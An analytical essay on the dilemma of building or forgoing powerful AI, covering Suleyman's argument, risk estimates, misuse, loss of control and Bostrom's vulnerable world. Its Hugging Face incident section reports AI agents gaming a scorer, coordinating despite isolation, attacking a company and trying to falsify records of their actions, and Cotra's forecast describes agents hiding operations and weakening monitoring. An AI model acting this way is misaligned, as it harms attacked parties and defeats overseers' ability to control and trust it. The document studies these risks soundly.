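# The dilemma of building or not building powerful AI

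## What the dilemma claims

The dilemma of building or not building powerful AI is the claim that a society risks disaster whether it develops the technology or goes without it. The name comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now heads Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with the writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar, defines the dilemma as the "growing likelihood" that new technologies "and even their absence might lead to catastrophic and/or dystopian outcomes". A catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of states or human extinction. A dystopia is a lasting, oppressive social order that people cannot easily leave or overturn. The danger Suleyman sees in going without the technology is stagnation, a long halt or near halt in technological progress.

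The book treats AI together with synthetic biology, which is the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones. Most of the dangers in its first chapter, such as cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, could arise if many people had capable tools, even if no AI could outthink people. Other writers pose the same choice about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Hyper intelligence*, from the engineering association IEEE, distinguishes such a system from one that outperforms people only in a bounded set of tasks. For example, a program that beat every chess champion and every tax accountant but could not plan a wedding would not be superintelligent.

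### The argument of the first chapter

Suleyman starts from the historical claim that almost every foundational technology, from ploughs and pottery to phones and planes, became cheaper and easier to use and spread nearly everywhere. He calls this a "seemingly immutable law", but his list can't support that claim. A technology counts as foundational largely because it spread, so the list leaves out inventions that people dropped or suppressed. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs add in *AI's Wave*, their 2024 review of *The Coming Wave* in Issues in Science and Technology, that professional historians would find the picture of successive waves simplistic. Still, Suleyman's argument only requires AI and synthetic biology to follow the pattern, and falling prices suggest that they do. In a summary of the book for a book club, Bhaskar and Suleyman point out that the cost of sequencing DNA has collapsed,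 and that computing feats which would have cost tens of millions of dollars a few years earlier had become widespread.

The next claim is that new tools put power within reach of far more people. A steam-powered factory, an aircraft carrier or a nuclear plant took capital that only governments and a rich few could raise. Suleyman recalls a seminar, shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, at which a professor described DNA synthesisers that cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a garage bench. The professor concluded that a single person probably already had the capacity to kill a billion people. Suleyman repeats this estimate without a calculation. People in the room objected that diseases this deadly would be hard to make and that somebody could restrict access to the hardware and the databases. Suleyman attributes their reaction to "pessimism aversion", his term for the habit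 of looking away from bad news. He may be right about the mood in the room, but that would not make the professor's estimate correct.

Even so, he does not recommend abandoning these technologies, because he thinks societies need them to cope with climate change and ageing populations and to supply food. He also expects large gains in medicine and clean energy. A society has three options. It can abstain from building, build and let anyone use and adapt the technology, or build and keep the technology under strict control.

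Under openness, the tools spread until somebody causes a catastrophe, on purpose or by accident. Under strict control, governments that fear such a catastrophe slow the spread by authoritarian means. This requires mass surveillance, and Suleyman describes a drift towards everything and everyone being watched all the time. Under abstention, bans and moratoriums hold the technology back. Suleyman doubts that states or companies would give up something so valuable. He also thinks holding it back would be dangerous, because technologically stagnant societies have been unstable and prone to collapse. He names no such society in the chapter.

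### Premises and conclusion

Suleyman writes this as a story of mounting pressure, and he hedges as he goes. With the hedges taken out, it becomes an argument that a reader can check line by line:

1. Useful technologies become cheaper and easier to use, and they spread.
2. AI and synthetic biology will spread in the same way, and they will give small groups, even single people, the power to do enormous harm.
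3. If societies build these technologies and leave them open, somebody will therefore cause a catastrophe sooner or later.
4. Only control strict enough to require watching everyone can prevent this, and such control amounts to a dystopia.
5. Societies that go without the technologies stagnate, and stagnant societies tend to collapse.
6. Open development, strict control and abstention are the only options.
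7. Conclusion: every option leads to a catastrophic or dystopian outcome.

Setting aside the word "tend", the conclusion follows if the premises hold. Several of them are stronger than anything Suleyman wrote. He says that tight control of technology "could become part of a drift" to total surveillance, whereas premise 4 is that such surveillance is unavoidable. Premise 6 is the easiest to challenge, since openness and control come in degrees. A government can license DNA synthesisers without monitoring everyone's home, for example. In Air University's review of *The Coming Wave*, Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force objects that Suleyman overlooks incremental adaptation, in which people gradually adjust to the technologies and avoid the worst case. His objection also applies to premise 3, because even fairly open development need not end in catastrophe if people adapt quickly enough.

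### The weak reading and the strong reading

The dilemma can mean that every option carries some serious risk (the weak reading) or that every option is likely to end badly (the strong reading). Suleyman's wording supports both. He writes that the likelihood of each catastrophe "may be small", and a page later that "sooner or later" a powerful generation of technology leads humanity to catastrophe or dystopia. The glossary definition refers to a growing likelihood, which fits either reading because a risk that doubles from 1 per cent to 2 per cent is still low.

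The weak reading, that both building and not building carry risk, is easy to accept. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), who favours building, accepts it at the outset of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argues that the choice is between "different risky trajectories", with no safe baseline, since everyone also dies if nobody builds it. But the weak reading doesn't settle whether to build. A man with chest pains runs some risk whether he drives to hospital or stays at home, but the two risks aren't equal. Someone who accepts the weak reading can favour rapid development or a worldwide moratorium, depending on how large she thinks each risk is.

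Anyone who defends the strong reading has to say how likely a bad end is on each of the three branches, and over what period. The probability has to be high on all three, so the strong reading would be false if any one branch had only a 5 per cent chance of disaster.

Nobody can estimate such figures from past frequencies, because there is no precedent. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, instead treats probability as the degree of belief that a reasonable observer should hold on the available evidence. In his example, a cave that may contain a hungry lion is unsafe for someone who cannot tell, even if it turns out to be empty. He reports that people who had studied the question typically put the risk of an existential catastrophe (one that ends humanity or permanently wrecks its prospects) at 10 to 20 per cent for the century, but he warns that such estimates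 rely heavily on subjective judgement. Taken at face value, they fit the weak reading better than the strong one, though Suleyman's catastrophes include lesser disasters that may be more likely. Bostrom also gives a reason to distrust very low estimates. If an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake is probably much greater, and most of the real risk may come from that possibility.

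### Risks over time

The phrase "sooner or later" concerns risk over time, which can be described by a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Human death is a familiar example. Bostrom estimates that a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has a roughly 0.05 to 0.08 per cent chance of dying in a given year. If that chance stayed at 0.07 per cent for life, the person could expect to live another 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400. People live far shorter lives because their hazard rate rises as they age.

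If the chance of a disaster is the same every year, *h*, then the chance of at least one within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. At 0.1 per cent a year, this is about 10 per cent over a century, and at 1 per cent a year, about 63 per cent. Over enough centuries, the chance approaches certainty. Suleyman can therefore say without contradiction that a catastrophe is unlikely in any given year and that one will happen eventually.

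The inference fails, however, if the hazard rate falls fast enough. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total chance of disaster over all future time stays below 2 per cent. So the strong reading depends on a forecast that cheaper and more powerful tools will raise the hazard rate at least as fast as defences and laws lower it. Suleyman believes this, and writes that the chances of getting through shrink as the technology becomes cheaper, more powerful and more pervasive. In the first chapter he doesn't estimate the speed of either effect.

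State risk builds up with the time spent in a dangerous condition. Step risk comes from making a transition and does not depend on how long the transition takes. According to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, the distinction appears to go back to Bostrom. Its example of a state risk is an asteroid strike, which is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029 because more time will have passed. Bostrom gives an example that involves both kinds. A patient with advanced heart disease faces a small chance of a fatal attack every day she leaves it untreated, which is state risk. If she has bypass surgery, she faces a much larger chance of dying during the operation, which is step risk, but gains many more years of life if she survives.

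Delay affects the two kinds of risk differently. Every extra year adds to a state risk. With a step risk, waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to make the step safer, as when the patient waits for a better surgeon. The EA Forum entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, which fits the launch of a superintelligence but fits Suleyman's open branch less well. A world in which anyone can cheaply make a pathogen stays dangerous for as long as it lasts, so his catastrophe is largely a state risk. People arguing about "the risk of AI" can reach opposite conclusions about waiting and both be right if they mean different kinds of risk.

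### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. In an earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, Bostrom compares such outcomes to an individual's death, permanent severe brain injury or lifetime in prison. A broken leg is not comparable because it heals.

Extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe. Bostrom also counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes near the highest feasible level of technology, and he suggests that a stable global regime might cause this by blocking further technological change. Both control and abstention can therefore end in an existential catastrophe that kills nobody. The loss must be permanent, so a century of stagnation followed by recovery would not count, and neither would a plague that killed half the world's people if the survivors eventually rebuilt.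 The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), cautions that the notion is not completely clear and asks, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value.

### Containment and the narrow path

*An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (Suleyman, 2025) defines containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and if necessary close down a technology at every stage of its development and deployment. This includes stopping a technology from spreading in the first place. Containment is hard because inventors quickly lose control of what they release. Edison intended the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified that most people just wanted to play music. Refrigerator makers did not intend to damage the ozone layer.

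If containment worked without mass surveillance, it would open what Suleyman calls the narrow path, a balance between openness and closure that avoids both catastrophe and dystopia. Claiming that this path exists amounts to denying premise 6. His first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and ends by saying that it "must be possible". He means that people need containment, which doesn't show that they can achieve it. For that, he relies on ten practical steps at the end of the book.

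Suleyman names four features that make AI and synthetic biology harder to contain than other cheap and widespread technologies. Asymmetry means that a small actor can do great damage to a large one. According to the study guide SuperSummary, his example is the band of Ukrainian programmers, drone hobbyists and soldiers who used cheap drones carrying small explosives to attack Russian vehicles and a supply base in 2022. Hyper-evolution means that the technology improves faster than institutions can adapt. While he was writing the book, new AI models and products came out every week and sometimes every day. Omni-use means that the technology has many uses. An AI that can plan and run a hospital could also help to plan an invasion, so a regulator cannot simply ban the dangerous product and keep the useful one. Autonomy means that a system acts without a person directing each step. Mitcham and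 Fuchs quote his expectation that AI systems will be "conducting their own R&D cycles".

In 2023 Suleyman expected AI to reach human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks within three years. Jack Clark's *Import AI 458* (2026), the text of a lecture he gave at Oxford that May, lists milestones in AI's progress. AI passed a bar exam in March 2023, reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and gold in 2025, and helped to write new mathematical proofs. Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic, the AI company that Clark co-founded, has since found previously unknown flaws in software. Anthropic's models now write most of the company's own code, and in one experiment a single person directed nine AI agents in research on making AI safe. Clark has a commercial interest in AI, and outsiders can check the olympiad results more easily than the claims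 about work inside Anthropic. He thinks that an AI able to develop its own successor could arrive within two years. In the same lecture he says that one can construct plausible scenarios in which AI kills everyone on the planet, and that building it is one of the best ways for humanity to advance.

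## How building powerful AI could end in catastrophe

People who fear an AI catastrophe have different events in mind. A few people might use AI to kill on a huge scale. AI systems might act against the people who run them and be impossible to stop. Or AI might help cause a war between states or a general collapse of order. Suleyman's open branch is mostly about misuse, while much of the public alarm of 2026 has been about loss of control.

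Each of these stories is a chain of steps, and the catastrophe happens only if every step does. The chance of the whole chain is the chance of the first step times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Five steps at 50 per cent each give about 3 per cent, and five steps at 90 per cent each give 59 per cent, so moderate disagreements about each step become large disagreements about the outcome. The method can mislead, because splitting a story into enough steps can make anything look improbable. Several chains can also lead to the same disaster, so the chance of any one chain can understate the total risk.

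### Deliberate misuse

Suppose a few people set out to use AI to kill millions with an engineered pathogen. They must get past a developer's safeguards or use a model that has none, and the model must supply something they lack. They must then make the pathogen in a laboratory and release it in a way that lets it spread, and public health measures must fail to stop it in time.

The most disputed step is whether an AI system can supply what a beginner lacks. Language models outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but laboratory work also takes practical skill that these tests don't measure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked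 without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, but only half could use language models. These were leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI help did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI help (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it.

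Other results slightly favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In a pooled analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

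These results count against the idea that a chatbot of mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a virologist within two months. They are a poor guide to how much one would help a trained biologist or a well-funded team, who would start much closer to success. Five beginners finished the core tasks with only the internet, so part of the barrier was low even without AI, although making a virus that could kill millions is much harder than making the laboratory virus in the trial. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares such work to Lego without instructions and says the whole thing collapses if one piece is out of place.

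The trial does not show how much newer models would help the same beginners. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in 2026, and some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* read this as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. But a company can withhold a model for many reasons, including the model's skill at finding software flaws, so the decision does not show how much Mythos would help a novice in a laboratory.

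Cyberattacks don't require a laboratory, because most of the work takes place in software. The doubtful step is the last one, from damaged computers to mass death. The institute's typical expert expects the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Such losses would hurt, but they are far from a catastrophe. To cause one, an attacker would have to disable something like power or water supplies across a large area for long enough that large numbers of people died.

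### Loss of control

The most pessimistic argument about AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The title of their 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, is also its thesis. If anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, they write in a passage that *IABIED Book Review* quotes, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

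1. Nothing about the human level of ability stops AI from passing it, and companies are trying to get there. MIRI's *The Problem*, a separate statement of the case, points out that the leading companies openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can.
2. Developers grow these systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and nobody can look at the numbers and read off what the system will pursue.
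3. Training therefore produces goals that went together with high scores during training, which need not be the goals the developers wanted. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans invented contraception.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. A sufficiently capable system would therefore have reason to take control from people, even if it bore them no ill will.
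5. A superintelligence would win the resulting conflict, and people would not get a second try.

Yudkowsky and Soares combine steps 3 and 5 to argue that catastrophe is nearly certain. They say that only a narrow range of AI goals would let humans survive and flourish, and that developers with no reliable way to aim for that range will almost surely miss it on the one attempt that counts.

The third step is the most disputed. Developers can test a system in thousands of situations and retrain it based on the results, whereas evolution had no way to check whether early humans would one day want contraception. Developers can also inspect a system's internal workings to some extent. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that all such tests take place while the system is too weak to take over, and that good behaviour then is poor evidence of good behaviour later. The disagreement is largely about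 how gradually AI will become more capable. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, developers can learn something about the next one from their mistakes on weaker systems. Those lessons would be much less useful after a sudden jump in capability.

Critics also question the last step, because an AI would have to act on the physical world to kill everyone. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, told Scripps News that he can easily imagine a smarter and more strategic AI tricking a person into building and releasing a virus. Soares suggested that it might use an automated biological laboratory instead. Xing's objection that making a working pathogen is delicate applies to both ideas. The strength of his objection depends on how far a superintelligence would surpass human biologists, and nobody has observed a superintelligence.

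Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that no evidence could count against the argument. They have a stake in the dispute, since they report that critics say their work will destroy the world. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, also demands falsifiability in the Scripps News article. The objection is fair to the prediction as a whole, since nobody would survive to confirm it, but less fair to the separate steps, which researchers can test. They can check whether trained systems pursue ends that their developers ruled out, whether they conceal what they do, and whether retraining fixes these problems. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, takes the middle position that the argument depends on questions nobody has yet resolved.

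The philosopher William MacAskill criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contends that nobody should be more than 90 per cent confident that all the conditions for a race to superintelligence to end well will be met, which leaves at least a 10 per cent chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that Yudkowsky and Soares don't argue for a 10 per cent chance, and that he had not been arguing against one. He is right that they argue for near-certainty, but their argument could fail to establish that and still leave a risk that few people would accept from any other technology.

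### The Hugging Face incident

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 was an unplanned test of some of the middle steps. The company was measuring how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step, could exploit known software flaws. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents given these tasks began to look for ways to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

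Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The agents had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would disqualify them for getting the answers by cheating.

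The incident shows that AI systems built with current methods can work together for days towards a goal that their instructions rule out. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and went ahead anyway. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had managed this in small tests that were easy to spot.

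The agents were after a passing score, and the attack does not show that they wanted power or meant people harm. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the most severe cases, an agent submitted malicious code under a misleading description. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public, although OpenAI had turned off the filters that would probably have blocked much of the attack.

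The investigation also does not explain why the agents behaved as they did. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but METR did not pursue this. Nor did METR examine how OpenAI's safeguards performed or a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause. The answers matter for the third step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The incident is evidence that developers can correct such goals if a simple fault in training caused the behaviour and a simple change removes it, but it supports the pessimists if the behaviour returns in subtler forms after each repair.

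The investigators acknowledged how much they might have missed. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential material from the report. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. There was far too much text for people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

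Cotra, one of the investigators, speaks for herself in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) and draws a much more alarming conclusion. She compares the incident with the cheating known six months earlier and writes that it feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She expects that within another six months AI agents will probably be able to set up and maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while people handed over more and more work.

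Cotra's forecast depends on rapid progress continuing and on companies failing to notice, and there is no scale for measuring a partial takeover. One reader of her article objected that most ways of seizing power would not be available in six months. Another suggested that "rogue agency" is a misleading name for a system that is simply trying very hard to complete its task. That may well be correct, but it is little reassurance, because the fourth step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only a system that treats people's restrictions as obstacles to its task, even if it has no malice.

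### War and breakdown between states

AI could lead to a catastrophic war even if it is obedient and not superintelligent. Governments would first have to rely on AI in weapons and military command, or fear a rival's AI so much that they consider acting first. A crisis would then have to arise in which either a system makes a serious error or a leader decides that waiting is more dangerous than attacking, and nobody intervenes in time. Finally, the fighting would have to cause mass death, which would probably take nuclear or biological weapons.

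David Krueger, who heads Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, says in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people increasingly delegate to AI even decisions about whom to kill in a war. The main dispute is whether this makes escalation more likely. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. An automated system that responded in seconds would leave no time for such a judgement. But better analysis of satellite data might have prevented the false alarm, so AI could reduce some dangers of war while adding others.

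A government that believes superintelligence will give its first owner a permanent advantage has a reason to attack before a rival finishes building it, even if the belief is false. Attempts to prevent AI could also start a war. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that states should destroy the data centres of countries that break limits on computing power, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A nuclear power might retaliate if its data centres were bombed.

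Order could also break down without a war. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered what might cause a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Panelists most often named errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, along with cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. An infrastructure failure becomes a catastrophe only if it spreads faster than engineers can repair it, and for a large region this would take unusually bad luck or unusually bad design.

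Wars, pandemics and blackouts happen without AI, so the relevant figure for deciding whether to build it is the risk it adds. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the panel's median estimate is a 15 per cent chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 10 per cent chance of one directly caused by AI. Some panellists doubted that anyone could separate the two, because they expect AI to be involved in nearly every kind of disaster.

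### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about such risks since 2016. In its fourth survey, the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human power, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The median in the 2023 survey was 5 per cent. The mean in the new survey was 18.3 per cent, raised by a minority who gave very large figures. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. The group collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It had invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580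 remained after the group removed those invited by mistake.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that researchers in one large survey gave answers from 0 to 100 per cent when asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The paper also describes putting the question to 241 language models, but their agreement with the human median is hardly independent evidence, since they learned from what people have written. Because the question covers both extinction and disempowerment, a researcher who expects AI to take over while leaving everyone alive gives the same kind of answer as one who expects extinction. Part of the 10 per cent may therefore reflect a fear of dystopia rather than extinction.

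The Forecasting Research Institute used a narrower definition in May and June 2026. It asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a span of five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI advances:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
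| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Treating the medians for rapid progress as one person's forecast gives a hazard rate of roughly 0.2 per cent a year until 2050 and 0.1 per cent a year after that. The medians combine many people's answers, but they still suggest that the typical expert expects the danger to ease after mid-century, whereas Suleyman expects it to keep growing.

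Other experts have given much higher probabilities for much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a greater than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current practice continued. With practical safety measures in place, five risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, still exceeded 10 per cent. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is more than 800 million deaths. The institute also asked about a smaller disaster, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050, compared with 70 per cent for the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually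 good record of prediction) and 35 per cent for the median member of the public.

Individual researchers' estimates vary even more. The L.A. Times reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 per cent, with no stated period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small October 2026 poll that asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30 per cent called it very plausible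 and 8 per cent not plausible at all. Because the poll asked about plausibility rather than probability, its results can't be compared directly with the other estimates.

All of these numbers are weak evidence. There are no past cases to check them against, and people who are good at building AI systems aren't necessarily good at forecasting their effects on the world. Physicists and weather forecasters frequently get to correct their predictions against results, which someone who predicts extinction by 2100 cannot do. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. IBTimes Australia reports that he also told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

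Researchers' answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the share who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38 to 51 per cent across different wordings. In the 2024 answers, researchers gave 2042 as the date by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. It is hard to see why automating any occupation would take another 56 years if machines could already do every task. Researchers whose answers are this inconsistent on a fairly concrete matter are unlikely to have a precise estimate of the chance of extinction.

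The 2023 survey's sample and framing are also in dispute. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the survey phrased the question. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts replied that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the survey's credibility. Worried researchers may have been keener to answer, though the 10 per cent response rate does not prove bias. AI Impacts itself thinks the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies. Those people may be better informed because they see unreleased systems, but they also work among colleagues who talk about extinction a lot, at companies that stand to profit from AI.

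Choosing whether to build still requires a judgement of this kind. A government that lets a company train a more powerful model has judged the risk acceptable, even if no official ever wrote down a figure. The sensible way to use the surveys is to ask how large the risk would have to be to change the decision. Someone who would stop at 1 per cent has to take seriously the median forecast for rapid progress, which is 10 per cent by 2100. Most of the surveys wouldn't matter to someone who would accept any risk below 50 per cent, but that person would have to show that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong.

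## How preventing catastrophe could end in dystopia

A government that wants to stop terrorists from building a nuclear bomb can concentrate on a few places, because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium and few plants can make either. If a terrorist could do as much damage with a laptop and cheap laboratory equipment, the government would have to worry about everyone who owned them. It would have to succeed nearly every time, since one failure could kill millions, so officials would need to watch people constantly, even in ordinary homes, and step in before anyone had committed a crime. A tyrant could use the same powers against anyone who tried to remove him. This reasoning underlies the fourth premise of Suleyman's argument, that only dystopian control can prevent a catastrophe once dangerous tools have spread.

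### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom gives the fullest version of this reasoning in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball so far by luck.

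Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Suppose he had also found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too. If governments banned research in nuclear physics, people would wonder why, and some would work it out. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but bits of glass would lie around for years. Bostrom's optimistic scenario includes police raids on private homes, paid informants and execution on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

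The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
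- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many people act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a drop in world GDP of more than half for over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity.

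Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The history of invention is some evidence against it, because no invention has yet devastated the world by his definition, and if one had, there would have been survivors to notice. But most past inventions could not have killed 15 per cent of humanity however they were used, so they are a poor guide to engineered viruses or advanced AI.

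He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Source of the danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual carries it out | Easy nuclear bombs |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain an incentive to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker almost unharmed |
| 2b | A great many people gain an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C |
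| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger, and people set it off by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Using AI to make a pathogen would be type 1. Bostrom places a race to superintelligence under type 2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a rival who accepts more risk. If all the developers cooperated but still misjudged the danger, the disaster would be type 0.

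The type matters because surveillance of citizens mainly addresses type 1. Watching eight billion people would do very little about the handful of companies and governments able to build a superintelligence. Someone who fears loss of control therefore has no reason to favour mass surveillance until small groups can afford to build one.

### Policing everyone

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He expects little from the first two. Ending all invention would mean giving up enormous benefits, though steering research away from its most dangerous branches could buy time. Changing motives does little against type 1 vulnerabilities, where a few attackers may be enough to devastate civilization. He suggests that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who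 would cause such destruction if they could, might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. A new weapon might let one person kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive. Over most of that range, halving the number of attackers would not change the outcome, because either half of them would still be enough or all of them would have been too few.

Preventive policing means stopping people before they act. Nick Bostrom imagines a system for doing this and deliberately gives it Orwellian names. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI interprets the video and sound in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view or send the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines watch the officers for abuse.

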